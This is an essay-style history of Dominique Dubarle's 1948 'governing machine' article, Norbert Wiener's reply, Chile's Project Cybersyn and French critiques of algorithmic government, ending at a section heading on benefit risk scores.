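# Dominique Dubarle's "machine à gouverner" (1948) as a precursor of debates on algorithmic government and AI risk

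## What Dubarle wrote in 1948 and how Wiener answered

The *machine à gouverner*, French for "governing machine", is an imagined state apparatus that collects data on a population, predicts how people will behave and computes the best political decision. Dominique Dubarle described it in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, in a review of *Cybernetics* by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener quoted the review at length in his next book and answered it. Later writers have cited the article as anticipating rule by computers. Its subjects have also returned in debates about artificial intelligence: how far governments should leave decisions to software, whether a small group could use such systems to dominate everyone else, and whether people could lose control of the systems.

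Dubarle (1907–1987) was a Dominican friar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic. According to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, he was later dean of philosophy at the Institut Catholique de Paris and wrote books on science and Christian thought.

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In feedback, one of its central ideas, a system compares the result of its action with its goal and uses the difference to correct the next action, as a thermostat does with a boiler. Wiener came to the subject partly through wartime work on anti-aircraft fire, where the gunner has to aim at where the aeroplane will be when the shell arrives. He took the name from the Greek word for a steersman. Johnson (2014) points out in *'French' Cybernetics* that the physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used *cybernétique* in the nineteenth century for a part of the science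 of government. Wiener did not know about this earlier political use.

Enrique Freymann, a Paris publisher, talked Wiener into writing the book in 1947. It came out in English on 22 October 1948, and Dubarle's review followed within ten weeks. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first reactions anywhere in the general press. At the time, hardly any computers in the modern sense existed, and there were none in France.

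### The case for a governing machine

A French collective of technology critics reprinted the whole article in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021). Dubarle starts with the big calculating machines that American engineers had built over the previous ten years. They filled more than a hundred square metres. One of them could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell needed to land, where a skilled person took at least two days. He thought their arrival probably mattered more than the atomic bomb. But he regarded the calculators as one species in a larger family, and he listed five other kinds, some already working and some still on paper:

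- machines that replace a missing sense, such as a device that lets a blind person read print by ear
- machines that sort information, and could compile a bibliography on any question from all the world's libraries
- machines that predict, which anti-aircraft crews already used
- machines that run a service, such as a postal cheque office and, a little later, a bank
- machines that play games, such as a chess machine that beats any average player and never misses a mate in three moves

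All of these machines, Dubarle says, collect data, work methodically on a set problem until they solve it, and carry out the solution if necessary. Their results can be decisions as well as knowledge. He then spends several paragraphs comparing a computer to a nervous system, with circuits as neurons and relays as synapses. He says a faulty program can even produce a sort of madness, in which the machine keeps doing absurd work until somebody stops it. When he turns to politics, he doesn't use this comparison and relies instead on the predicting machine and the playing machine.

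The political part begins with collective behaviour that shows some statistical regularity, such as markets and public opinion. Dubarle first imagines a machine that gathers figures on production and trade and works out the most probable course of events, given average human psychology and the measures a government could take. He then expands it into a state apparatus that covers every political decision, either in a world of many states or under a single world government. He writes that this apparatus might make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians and their usual institutions, "for good or for ill, who knows?"

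Dubarle considers whether such a machine is possible. Human affairs have only probable values, he reasons, so the machine would have to work with probabilities. The anti-aircraft predictor already does this, and its target is a pilot who knows that gunners are shooting at him, so prediction is possible in theory. The chess machine shows that a machine can also find the most favourable decision, at least within limits. Government resembles a game in the sense of John von Neumann's game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other players choose. Dubarle concedes that this game has incomplete rules, many players and a great deal of data.

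The two examples support his argument less than he suggests. A chess machine has all the rules and the whole board, and a pilot under fire can turn only as sharply as the aircraft allows. Nothing comparable limits how a population may respond to its government. Dubarle sees part of this and returns to it when he discusses his doubts.

If the machine did work, the State would become the shrewdest player on every board and the sole supreme coordinator of all the partial decisions. It could then force any other player in what Dubarle calls the "game of man" to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation according to the plan. It would do so merely by playing, without violence from outside the game (*sans violence étrangère*). A manufacturer who did not want to follow the plan, for example, might find that the State had foreseen the refusal and arranged prices, credit and supplies so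 that refusing meant bankruptcy.

Foresight alone would not give the State this power. A player who predicts every rival perfectly still cannot ruin them without controlling something they need. Dubarle's dilemma therefore depends on the State having control over resources as well as a computer. He gives it that control by making it the sole coordinator of everyone's decisions, but he does not explain how a state would gain that position.

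### Why the forecasts might fail

Dubarle does not expect the machine very soon, "perhaps fortunately". One serious obstacle is the volume of information to collect and process quickly. The harder one is the stability of prediction, meaning whether a forecast of human behaviour remains true once people react to it and to its results. The rules of the human game change, sometimes very fast, with the situations that the game creates and with the players' psychological reactions to each result. His example is the American presidential election of the month before, which Harry Truman won although the Gallup poll had forecast his defeat. The example only partly fits, because a poll can also fail when the sample is bad or voters decide late, even if nobody reacts to the forecast.

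An invented market shows the difficulty better; the figures are not Dubarle's. A planner announces how many tonnes of some good people will buy. Buyers expect a high forecast to mean high prices, so they buy less. Suppose that

actual demand = 120 − 0.5 × forecast

and that the planner uses each result as the next forecast. A forecast of 90 produces a demand of 75. A forecast of 75 produces 82.5, the next round gives 78.75, and the series settles at 80, the one figure that comes true when the planner announces it. Now let the buyers react more strongly:

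actual demand = 200 − 1.5 × forecast

The forecast that comes true is again 80, but starting at 90 leads to 65, then 102.5, then 46.25. The forecasts never settle because the error grows by half each time, instead of halving as it did in the first market.

A planner who knew the formula could solve it and announce 80 immediately in either market. Dubarle's objection still holds, because in his account the formula keeps changing. If the buyers in the first market shift to 150 − 0.5 × forecast, the correct forecast becomes 100. The planner finds this out only after announcing 80 and seeing people buy 110.

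Dubarle writes that, as far as one can judge, only two conditions could stabilise the game in the mathematical sense. In the first, most players are sufficiently unaware that those who know what is going on can exploit them, and may even organise a way of paralysing the consciousness of the masses. In the second, people have enough good will to leave matters to one or a few leaders, who enjoy arbitrary privileges for the sake of stability. Both make sense in the invented market. If buyers never notice the forecast, they do not react to it, so it does not change demand. Buyers who defer to the planner purchase whatever the plan announces, which makes any forecast come true.

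Dubarle calls this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, but he gives no derivation, and the word "only" is too strong. The buyers in the first market are neither unaware nor obedient, yet the market settles because their reactions are mild, which is enough as long as the pattern of reaction lasts. His claim is a plausible conjecture about politics, where reactions are often strong and patterns seldom last.

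If, as Dubarle conjectures, stability requires either a duped population or an arbitrarily privileged few, then the order the machine secures rests on an injustice, and the people who run it know that. He therefore ends with a warning. He sees the people of his century hesitating between endless turbulence and a political Leviathan that would make Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign look like a pleasant joke. The risk he describes is a vast world state that can give its people "statistical happiness" only by knowingly practising injustice, and he thinks any lucid person would find life there worse than hell. He then suggests, more mildly, that the teams creating cybernetics should add some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

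### Wiener's quotation and reply

English-speaking readers mostly know the article through Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He calls it a "very penetrating review" and quotes the political part in full, but leaves out the list of machines, with its postal cheque office and automatic bibliography. In his book, the governing machine comes after several pages on chess-playing computers and a remark by the engineer Claude Shannon that such a computer might be a first step towards a machine for evaluating military situations. Wiener presents Dubarle's idea as the chess machine "grown up and encased in a suit of armor".

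His English also departs from the French in places that matter.

| Dubarle's French | Closer English | Wiener's English |
|---|---|---|
| *mesures qu'il est possible de prendre* | measures that it is possible to take | "quantities which it is possible to measure" |
| *gouvernement unique de la planète* | single government of the planet | "human government of this planet" |
| *le meneur le plus avisé* | the shrewdest leader of the game | "the best-informed player" |
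| *définirait* | would define | "will define" |
| *meilleur des mondes* | *Brave New World* | "best of worlds" |
| *inconscience* | unawareness | "ignorance" |

The first change reduces the machine from weighing what a government could do, as it does in the French, to taking readings. Triclot also reads the French this way, since the model in his summary includes the effects of policy. The change of tense turns a conjecture into a forecast. *Le Meilleur des mondes* is the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the novel about a conditioned and contented population, and the phrase also appears under the newspaper headline. The English loses this allusion, and with it a clue to what Dubarle meant by statistical happiness. "Ignorance" suggests that people lack some information, whereas *inconscience* is closer to their not realising that they are in a game at all, which fits much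 better with the paralysed consciousness later in the same sentence.

This wording comes from the revised edition of 1954. In his introduction to the 1989 reprint of Wiener's book, Steve Heims says that the revision differs significantly from the first edition and that some of the blunter comments were lost. At least one clause in the answer to Dubarle, on what "the developments of the 1950s have already shown", is very unlikely to have appeared in the first edition of 1950. 1954 is therefore the safer date for the reply as people now quote it.

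For Wiener, the real danger is that "a human being or a block of human beings" may use governing machines, helpless by themselves, to increase their control over everyone else. He adds that political leaders may instead do without the machines and control people through techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if a machine had conceived them. He does not fear that the governing machine will take control of humanity on its own, because it is far too crude to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. Later in the chapter, however, he warns that a machine able to learn need not decide as people would.

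In Dubarle's article, the State uses the machine, and alert players exploit unaware ones. He did not suggest that the machine itself would take over, so Wiener is setting aside a fear that his readers might have. Wiener's own worry about a controlling group is close to the second half of Dubarle's article, but he had already raised a similar one in *Cybernetics*, the book Dubarle was reviewing. In a passage that Heims quotes, Wiener considers the hope that the new science will do more good than its contribution to "the concentration of power" does harm, and finds that hope very slight. In the second edition, he wrote that the social dangers had "risen well above the horizon".

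Dubarle attributes the machine's limits to rules that shift as people react, and Wiener attributes them to the variety of people. Wiener argues that the machine cannot yet take into account the vast range of probability in human life, and that it could dominate only a society in the last stages of increasing entropy, where the statistical differences between individuals have vanished. Entropy is the physicist's measure of disorder, and Wiener uses the term here to describe a uniform population in which no one does anything unlikely. Human variety gives him a reason for hope that Dubarle lacks, although it depends on the limits of the machines of his day.

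Wiener also widens the idea from an apparatus that a state might one day possess, as Dubarle had imagined, to institutions that reason like one. He thinks that a sort of governing machine already operates on both sides of the Cold War, without any single computer. It is a mechanistic technique in the hands of "a machine-like group of men" who make policy with the help of game theory. Almost any bureaucracy with a doctrine could qualify under this version, which makes examples much easier to find.

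Readers have disagreed about the tone of the article and of Wiener's reply. Pontoizeau (2016), in *La pluralité des rapports à la technique et la science politique plurielle*, calls Dubarle's article virulent and the exchange a lively debate. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, compares the article with a philosopher's 2014 warning against the reign of probability and finds Dubarle less alarmist. Moatti's reading is more accurate for most of the text, where Dubarle plainly enjoys the machines, but the final paragraphs are as dark as anything in the later literature. "Debate" is too strong a word for the exchange, since Wiener praises the review, corrects no error in it and endorses its call for an anthropologist and a philosopher, on the grounds that people must know "why we wish to control" man as well as how.

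### Dubarle's retreat and Triclot's reading

Dubarle sounded less alarmed by September 1950, when the Catholic intellectual review *Esprit* published a group of articles on "thinking machines". They included an editorial by its new director, Albert Béguin, and a long piece by Dubarle, which Triclot compares. Inspired by Dubarle's 1948 article, Béguin described an inhuman, Kafkaesque city where the only joy would be to see everything working well. He attacked technocrats, who he said based their claim to rule on technical knowledge instead of political consent and recognised no law but measurable efficiency and statistics. Dubarle assured readers that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that "we have before us the time to think about it".

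Triclot describes this as a deflationary strategy, and Dubarle did drop the political vision and turn to what mathematics could do with human facts. But his technical judgement had barely changed in two years, since he had already written in 1948 that the machine would not arrive very soon. He did, however, stop warning of a hell for lucid souls, a theme Béguin had taken over.

Triclot argues more broadly that the dystopia had a technical purpose. In 1948 nobody in France could point to a computer and say what it was for, so Dubarle explained the new machines by imagining them in charge of a whole society. Triclot traces about half of Dubarle's list of machines to Wiener's book and the rest, the automatic bibliography and the administrative machines, to an article that the French computing pioneer Louis Couffignal published in February 1948. Couffignal modelled his own design on an office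 of human calculators with a good division of labour. It had no stored program or large memory, and the project failed in 1952. On this reading, Dubarle's governing machine extends the French calculating office to the whole world.

This also explains why Dubarle missed the idea that a modern computer is a universal machine, able to do any task a program can describe because it stores the program in memory like any other data. Alan Turing had already treated this idea as central. Dubarle comes close to it only in a parenthesis, where he mentions that a calculator can change its own wiring as it runs, and his list mixes digital calculators with analogue gun predictors as if they were the same sort of thing. The omission does little harm to his political argument, because neither the ruin-or-cooperation dilemma nor the two stabilising conditions depend on how the machine works inside. But it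 meant that he foresaw an enormous special-purpose installation controlled by a state, and had no reason to foresee cheap general-purpose machines that everyone would have.

Triclot overstates one point when he says Dubarle announced a complete mechanisation of political decision by a supercomputer that would always be right. Dubarle claimed the best decision only "within certain limits". His verb for what the machine does for politicians, *suppléer*, can mean either to make up for their failings or to stand in for them, so he left open whether anyone would still decide.

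### Five questions, and what "precursor" means

That open point is the first of five questions that make it possible to compare Dubarle's machine with later systems:

1. Who decides? Dubarle names the State, but does not say who within it sets the aims.
2. What is known about people, and how does the system model them? Dubarle thinks of production, markets and opinion, together with an average psychology. He mentions no files on individuals.
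3. How does the system obtain compliance? In the article, by making refusal ruinous.
4. What keeps its predictions stable? Dubarle's answer is a population that is either unaware or deferential.
5. Does the machine have aims of its own? Dubarle gives it none, and Wiener thought the machines of his time incapable of them.

The word "precursor" also needs care, because it can mean three things when applied to Dubarle. It can mean that he said something early, which a date is enough to establish. It can mean that he influenced the people who said it later, which requires evidence that they read him, such as Wiener's long quotation or Béguin's editorial. Or it can mean that his forecast proved right, which requires evidence of what governments and their machines later did.

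## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971–1973

Philippe Rivière connected Dubarle's machine with a real government in a 2010 article for *Le Monde diplomatique*. He opens with the 1948 review and then turns to Chile's Project Cybersyn, which he calls the first real experience of the power of machines. Salvador Allende's socialist government tried to manage nationalised industry with this network of telex machines and one computer.

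Rivière offers Chile as a contrast to the machine Dubarle imagined, despite their apparent similarity. He says the word "cybernetics" brings to mind a central power that controls people through a thousand channels of communication, and he presents Chile as proof that this picture is false. He also draws on Andrew Pickering, a historian of British cybernetics, who thinks its practitioners rejected control in the sense of domination.

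Eden Medina, a historian of technology at MIT, has written the main histories of the project, including the article *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), its Spanish translation, *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), and the book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). Her article does not mention Dubarle, but it shows that Stafford Beer, the British management consultant behind Cybersyn, drew on the same source as Dubarle, Wiener's *Cybernetics*. A friend gave Beer a copy in 1950, and Beer wrote to Wiener about using its ideas in the steel industry and visited him at MIT.

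### How the system worked

Allende took office in November 1970 and wanted to bring about socialism by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 the state ran twelve of the country's twenty largest companies and had nationalised more than 150 enterprises, according to Medina in *How to Manage a National Economy*. Workers had seized some factories themselves, and fewer than a quarter of the firms taken over in the first year were on the government's list. CORFO, the state development agency, had to run these firms but had no experience of doing so. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the agency, wrote to Beer in July 1971 to ask for advice.

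Beer based his answer on his "viable system model", which divides any lasting organisation into five levels, by analogy with the human nervous system. In a state company, the individual plants form level one. Level two carries their figures to one another and upwards, and level three is the manager of daily operations. Planners work at level four, and the head of the company sets its general direction at level five. They intervene in production only if the operations manager cannot solve a serious problem in a reasonable time. Beer thought the same five levels recurred inside every plant, company, industry and nation.

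The model draws partly on the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs as much variety as the thing it controls. No office in Santiago could have a response ready for everything that might go wrong in a hundred factories. Beer therefore had both a technical and a political reason to leave most problems to the people nearest to them.

In the design that Medina describes, a problem would pass through the system like this:

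1. Engineers visited a factory, chose about five important figures, such as energy use and raw materials, and set a normal range for each. They also recorded the share of employees absent each day, as a measure of "social unease".
2. The factory sent its figures to Santiago once a day by telex, a machine that types messages to others like it over a communications line.
3. Technicians ran the figures through a program called Cyberstride on a mainframe, one of the large shared computers of the time. The program discarded every figure within its normal range.
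4. If a figure left its range, the factory's government-appointed manager received a warning and had a fixed time to deal with the problem as he saw fit.
5. If the problem persisted, the warning went to the committee for that industry, then to CORFO's management, and finally to an operations room for the most senior officials.

Beer called the choice of the time limit "designing freedom", since a longer limit gave the factory more independence.

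Cyberstride was also designed to detect problems early, using Bayesian statistics to revise the probability of each possible explanation as new evidence arrived. Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, lists the program's possible explanations for an unusual figure: a linear trend, an exponential trend, a lasting jump to a new level, or a passing anomaly. In an invented example, a mill that normally makes 100 tonnes a day reports 88, and a passing anomaly and a lasting drop seem equally likely. If the drop is lasting, the chance of another figure near 88 the next day is one in two. If the cause has passed, the chance is one in twenty. A second figure of 88 is ten times more likely under a lasting drop, so it raises the probability of that explanation from 50 to about 91 per cent. One more day's data is enough to justify a warning, provided that it arrives promptly.

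Rivière says that an IBM 360/50 processed the figures every day, but processing was often delayed. The project started on that machine, which was the most powerful available and in high demand. When delays passed 48 hours, the team moved to a less busy Burroughs 3500. The national computer company owned four mainframes and could spare time on only one for Cybersyn. Managers also had to be reminded constantly to send their data. A researcher whom Beckett interviewed in *Santiago Dreaming* said that people in the project had described getting the figures as "like pulling teeth".

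### The October strike

The telex network proved useful in a crisis it was not designed for. In October 1972 a 40,000-member association of lorry owners went on strike to oppose a planned state haulage company. Shopkeepers, bank employees and professional bodies joined the strike, which threatened to bring down the government.

Flores set up an emergency centre where officials followed about 2,000 telex messages a day from across the country. Twenty telex machines ran at once in the industrial command room. The messages showed which roads were open, where fuel and raw materials were running short, and where the government's lorries were. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, told Medina that the network allowed officials to coordinate about 200 lorries with loyal drivers against the 40,000 strikers. These figures come from participants, whose accounts agree that the government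 had very few vehicles and used them well.

The computer seems to have had no part in coordinating the response to the strike. In *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi goes through Medina's book with page references and finds no sign that the coordination used Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle. He says that telegrams would have worked too, and that the telexes' main advantage over the telephone was a written record. The network did not break the strike, which ended when Allende brought senior military officers into his cabinet. Shalizi's view that the telexes gave the government time and a better bargaining position fits the evidence well. During a second lorry strike, in August 1973, the government again used the network to find vehicles and open roads, but it could not stop attacks on the lorries, buses and trains that were still running.

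After the first strike, CORFO used the network to produce a daily report on production, transport and bottlenecks, with data a few days old. Economic statistics had previously taken six months. The network improved the government's information, but by much less than newspapers would soon claim.

### The operations room and the headlines

Rivière contradicts himself about the operations room. He writes that the team began to conceive a prototype in the style of *Star Trek* which never saw the light of day, but later says that Allende ordered the room moved to the presidential palace in September 1973. Medina's histories show that the team built a prototype, and that Allende sat in one of its seven fibreglass chairs on 31 December 1972 and pushed the buttons. The summer heat had made the electronics malfunction, and the wrong slides came up. "The projectors went crazy," one of the designers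 recalled. The room never went into regular use, and the coup prevented the move to the palace.

Even if the operations room had worked reliably, it would have been less automatic than it looked. The wall screens showed slides that an assistant behind the wall loaded into projectors, and graphic designers drew the charts by hand. When a warning reached the room, the same assistant put up a strip of acrylic tape with the company's name and an up or down arrow.

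On 7 January 1973, a week after Allende's visit, the London *Observer* ran the headline "Chile run by computer". That month the Chilean weekly *Ercilla* wrote about "Mr Beer's 'Big Brother'", and the right-wing magazine *Qué Pasa* told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer. These reports greatly exaggerated Cybersyn's power. Marginal Revolution's *Project Cybersyn* (2009), by contrast, calls the project "a bit of a joke" in which about the only thing that worked was the telex machines. This is largely right about the computing but undervalues the network. By May 1973, according to Allende's message to Congress, 26.7 per cent of the nationalised enterprises, which earned half of the sector's revenue, had some connection to the system.

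### Local freedom or central control

Rivière's case that Cybersyn disproves the fear of central control rests mostly on what its makers intended. Beer met Allende on 12 November 1971 to explain the model. Allende insisted that the system behave in a "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic manner", as Medina reports from Beer's memoir. When Beer came to level five, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). The remark is ambiguous because Allende identified the people with the level that Beer had assigned to the president.

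Beer seems to have meant what he said about workers. He wanted them to model their own factories because he believed nobody knew a plant better than the man who spent his life in it. The operations room had large buttons instead of keyboards, partly so that workers' committees could use it one day. Allende was less consistent, since he also told the French writer Régis Debray that his government favoured a centralised economy in which companies would follow the state's production plans.

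Cybersyn was more centralised in practice than in design. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered that his office sent each day's results straight to CORFO without notifying the factory managers or following Beer's warning procedure. Medina writes in her later book, which Shalizi quotes, that staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, "all at the same time". The two accounts disagree about whether managers heard of a problem, but in both, central officials knew immediately. The grace period meant to protect a factory's independence therefore depended on those officials choosing not to act.

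Workers had little part in Cybersyn. Engineers had instructions to build the models with workers' committees, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with management. Most workers never learned that the project existed. According to Álvarez and Gutiérrez in *El proyecto Cybersyn*, Espejo admitted that communication between companies also stayed very poor, partly for technical reasons but mainly because of habit and the way the team had designed the system. One of the engineers warned Beer in April 1973 that the result might be more bureaucracy.

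Except for Espejo's admission and the passage from the book, all of this evidence was already in Medina's 2006 article, which Rivière quotes several times. He cites its account of Beer's belief that companies would have almost complete control of their own operations, but leaves out how differently things turned out. His conclusion is therefore too strong. Chile shows that people could design a cybernetic system for local autonomy, but the same equipment served central supervision with very little change.

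Beer wrote in April 1973 that if others took his invention apart and used only the tools, those tools could become "instruments of oppression". That year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. The Chilean officers who overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 also took an interest in Cybersyn, but could not understand it and dismantled the operations room.

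### Comparison with Dubarle's machine

Cybersyn comes closest to the modest economic device with which Dubarle begins his political argument. The telexes gathered production figures, and the team was also building CHECO, an economic simulator on which ministers could try out policies. Tests on national statistics gave disappointing results, and CHECO never got past the experimental stage.

The resemblance ends when Dubarle extends his machine to every political decision. In Chile, people made all the decisions. Cyberstride flagged unusual figures but had no goals, so officials and managers had to find the remedy. Its data covered coal, cloth and absences, and it contained no model of how citizens think. Beer did propose another project, Cyberfolk, which would have put dials in a sample of homes so that people could signal approval or disapproval while watching a political speech. This would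 have given the government a continuous reading of public opinion, one of Dubarle's subjects, but Cyberfolk got no further than a few prototype dials.

Cybersyn also had no way to ruin those who refused to take part. The team sometimes had to offer managers a free telex machine to win them over, and Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, dropped the project when a supportive manager left. The government did use the network against opponents in the two lorry strikes, as a player in something like Dubarle's game. In October 1972 it probably knew more about what was happening across the country than the strikers did, but it still had to compromise because it had 200 lorries and they had thousands.

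Dubarle's doubts about prediction hold up best. Chileans in 1973 were neither unaware nor deferential, so the country met neither of his conditions for stable forecasts. Medina writes that the engineers were trying to model a changing economy with only some of the variables they needed, while inflation, hoarding and American pressure mattered more every month. She adds that workers behaved as self-aware individuals who could criticise and oppose the state, not as one more factor of production. Beer concluded that his model could not represent the changes of the Allende years. Cyberstride could revise a mill's forecast every day, but this did not help when the strike stopped the lorries that supplied the mill.

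Dubarle was a precursor of Cybersyn only because he imagined a related device earlier. There is no evidence that he influenced the project, and the Chilean experience supports his reasons for doubting the machine more than his forecast of what it could do.

### Plans to bring it back

Cybersyn has since become popular with people who want computers to plan the economy. The New Statesman described a festival session on "cybernetic socialism" with Espejo as speaker, and wrongly reported that the control room had two mainframes. The project had one, which was housed elsewhere. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024), written from the left, is less enthusiastic and calls the project "a masterful branding effort". Shalizi thinks that a finished Cybersyn would have been what managers now call a dashboard, a display of indicators with alerts, and that its software would run easily on a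 phone today. He adds that managers who knew the centre was watching might have falsified their figures, a problem that Medina does not discuss.

In *A machine-learning software-systems approach to capture social, regulatory, governance, and climate problems*, Tucker (2020) proposes an "enhanced CyberSyn" that would use machine learning to advise governments on everything from regulation to diplomacy. This proposal is much closer to Dubarle's governing machine than anything Beer and Flores built in Santiago. The system would answer questions about what would happen if the government acted differently, which Dubarle's machine was meant to do and Cyberstride never did. Tucker wants politicians to keep making the daily decisions, but writes that the machine will have to be built even if most people do not want it. Tucker also overstates Cyberstride's role in late 1972, saying that it successfully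 managed the affairs of state, when officials with telex machines kept supplies moving.

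## French critics of computerised government and Rouvroy's "algorithmic governmentality"

Tucker treats a governing machine as something to build, but French writers who have used Dubarle's phrase since 1980 have mostly meant it as a warning. They have tended to leave out his reasons for doubting that the machine would work.

### From Dubarle to the QR code

Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the school that trains France's senior civil servants, wrote about *machines à gouverner* in *Le Monde* on 11 October 1980. His article, as Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted it, does not name Dubarle. Dubarle had imagined a State that outplays everyone, while Kalfon worried about files. He counted 120,000 computerised files in France and said that the average French person appeared in 200 of them. If officials linked the files, they would have an ideal portrait of each person, which that person might feel pushed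 to resemble. Computers could also deduce things that people had never disclosed, or even suspected, about themselves.

Kalfon did not expect machines to rule. He wrote that a machine is capable of anything except machination, because people always choose the questions it answers. He thought the gravest danger was ideological. If everyone believed computers were infallible, the people in charge could hide behind them.

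In 2001 the radical French collective Tiqqun opened *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*, an essay attacking cybernetics as a way of governing, with Dubarle's sentence about a time when the machine might make up for the inadequacy of politicians. The English translation has the machine "replace" this inadequacy, which is less ambiguous than Dubarle's *suppléer*. A second epigraph comes from an unnamed cybernetician of the 1970s, who wonders whether collective life might one day become entirely rational. Beside it, Dubarle looks like an enthusiast, although his article goes on to doubt the machine's forecasts and to warn of a world worse than hell.

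Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted both newspaper articles in October 2021. The group's introduction traces a development from 1948 through 1980 to France during the Covid pandemic, when people scanned a code on their phones to enter public places and a green or red signal showed whether they could go in. The introduction omits Dubarle's doubts about prediction. It quotes his remark that "we are only at the very beginning" as if it were about governing machines, but he was writing about faster calculators. It also quotes Kalfon's line that computerisation "tightens the net" but leaves out what follows, where he says that computers make cheating harder and asks whether the chance to cheat was really a freedom or merely a convenience.

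The QR code is a poor example of what Dubarle described, and resembles his machine only in putting people who refuse at a disadvantage. The French health pass applied a published rule on vaccination, tests and recovery. It did not forecast anyone's behaviour or compute a best decision. People knew what it required, which is why many of them could protest against it.

### Rouvroy and Berns's theory

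Two scholars in Belgium, the legal theorist Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns, developed a much fuller account of government by computer. In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), they describe a way of governing that uses automated data collection and analysis to model, anticipate and influence what people may do. "Governmentality" is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's word for the many ways of steering conduct, including those that need no laws or orders.

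The process starts with data collection. Governments gather data for security and to control spending, firms gather it for marketing, and people post much of it themselves. Most of it is traces people leave when they buy, travel or search. Computers store these traces by default, often before anyone knows what they will be used for, so people have little chance to give meaningful consent.

Software then searches the data for correlations. It generates hypotheses from the data, whereas a traditional statistician started with a hypothesis and tested it. The correlations make up profiles, such as "potential fraudster" or "high-potential pupil". People can usually see the individual facts about themselves, but rarely the profile built from them.

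Finally, an institution matches a person to a profile and acts on what the profile predicts, for example by refusing a loan or changing the price of insurance. Rouvroy and Berns expect institutions to act increasingly by changing people's surroundings, so that disobedience becomes unlikely without being forbidden.

Their best example is a flight from Brussels to Pisa. A traveller finds a ticket for €180, looks elsewhere for half an hour and returns to find that it now costs €230. The airline's software has detected the searches and the near departure date and given the traveller the profile "captive traveller". Alarmed by the rise, the traveller buys at once. On another computer with a different internet address, the ticket still costs €180.

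The authors do not name the airline or document the prices, so the example is an illustration, not evidence that airlines do this. It also fits poorly with their claim that this kind of government seems to make disobedience impossible, because a traveller who knows the trick can defeat it by changing computers.

The example does show what they mean by bypassing the reflective subject. A law is public before anyone acts, and a person can break it, accept the risk of punishment and argue about it in court. Nobody announces the rule that raises the price on a second visit to a website. The traveller reacts to the price rise as an alarm and never has to consider whether the rule is fair.

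Rouvroy and Berns are concerned about the "statistical double", the set of correlations on which institutions act. People have no relationship with this double and cannot recognise themselves in it, argue with it or explain themselves through it. Rouvroy and Berns therefore doubt that stronger individual rights over personal data would be enough, since profiling can also work with anonymous data. They do not claim that individuality is disappearing, and they point out that social networks encourage people to work obsessively on their identities.

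In the second half of their article, Rouvroy and Berns ask whether a government without fixed categories might set people free. The philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari had hoped for something similar when they praised networks that have no centre or hierarchy. Rouvroy and Berns answer that profiling has the form of such a network but does not bring the freedom. They argue that new ways of living come from mismatches between people, and from failures that force them to deal with one another, while profiling is meant to remove surprises in advance. They therefore most want to protect "the common", a shared space where people have to address each other across their differences.

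### How close this comes to Dubarle

Rouvroy and Berns cite neither Dubarle nor Wiener, and Rouvroy's later essay on the same subject (2016), in *La gouvernementalité algorithmique*, does not mention Dubarle. One documented link is that Berns co-edited a 2023 journal issue containing a study of the phrase *machine à gouverner*. He had therefore come across Dubarle's article by then, but the issue came ten years after the theory and does not show where the theory came from.

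In both accounts, however, power works without direct coercion. Dubarle's State wins "without violence from outside the game", and the airline in the Pisa example gets its €50 without giving an order. Both also depend on people not noticing what is happening. For Dubarle, alert players exploit this unawareness and may even organise it. In Rouvroy and Berns's account, it can arise without a plan, because people leave most of their data behind without thinking and never see their profiles.

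Compliance works differently in the two accounts, however. In Dubarle's, the threat of ruin secures cooperation only if the players understand the choice they face, whereas algorithmic governmentality works best when people never reach the point of choosing.

Dubarle also describes one supreme coordinator, while Rouvroy and Berns describe power spread across firms and agencies with different purposes. They do not think the machines have purposes of their own. They write that even software that learns depends on its designers' intentions and meets a demand from its users.

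The information used about people seems to have changed most since Dubarle wrote. His machine works with "the average psychology of men". The nineteenth-century Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet invented the average man, and he treated the average as an ideal as well as a description. Rouvroy and Berns say that data mining appears to break with Quetelet, since it adapts to each person's peculiarities and refers to no general norm.

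The break is smaller than it sounds. A "captive traveller" is anyone who behaves like earlier travellers who paid more, so the profile is still an average, taken over a small group instead of a nation. The paper half concedes this when it describes personalised marketing as really a finer division of the market. Present-day systems replace the single average psychology of Dubarle's machine with thousands that change every day. This lets an institution target people much more precisely, but does much less to help it know them as individuals.

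Rouvroy and Berns have far more confidence in the stability of machine prediction than Dubarle, who feared that people's reactions would spoil the forecasts. They argue that failure can no longer throw the system into crisis, because every wrong prediction produces new data that refines the profiles. But constant correction does not guarantee stability. In the first section's second invented market, the planner also updated after every failed forecast, and the errors kept growing. Updating helps only if the system learns faster than people change and their reactions to it are mild.

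The authors add that in screening for fraud, crime or terrorism nobody treats a false alarm as a failure, since the aim is to miss no real case, however many innocent people the system flags. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the system learns from every failure. If its operators do not count false alarms as mistakes, nothing leads it to produce fewer of them.

### A risk score for family benefits

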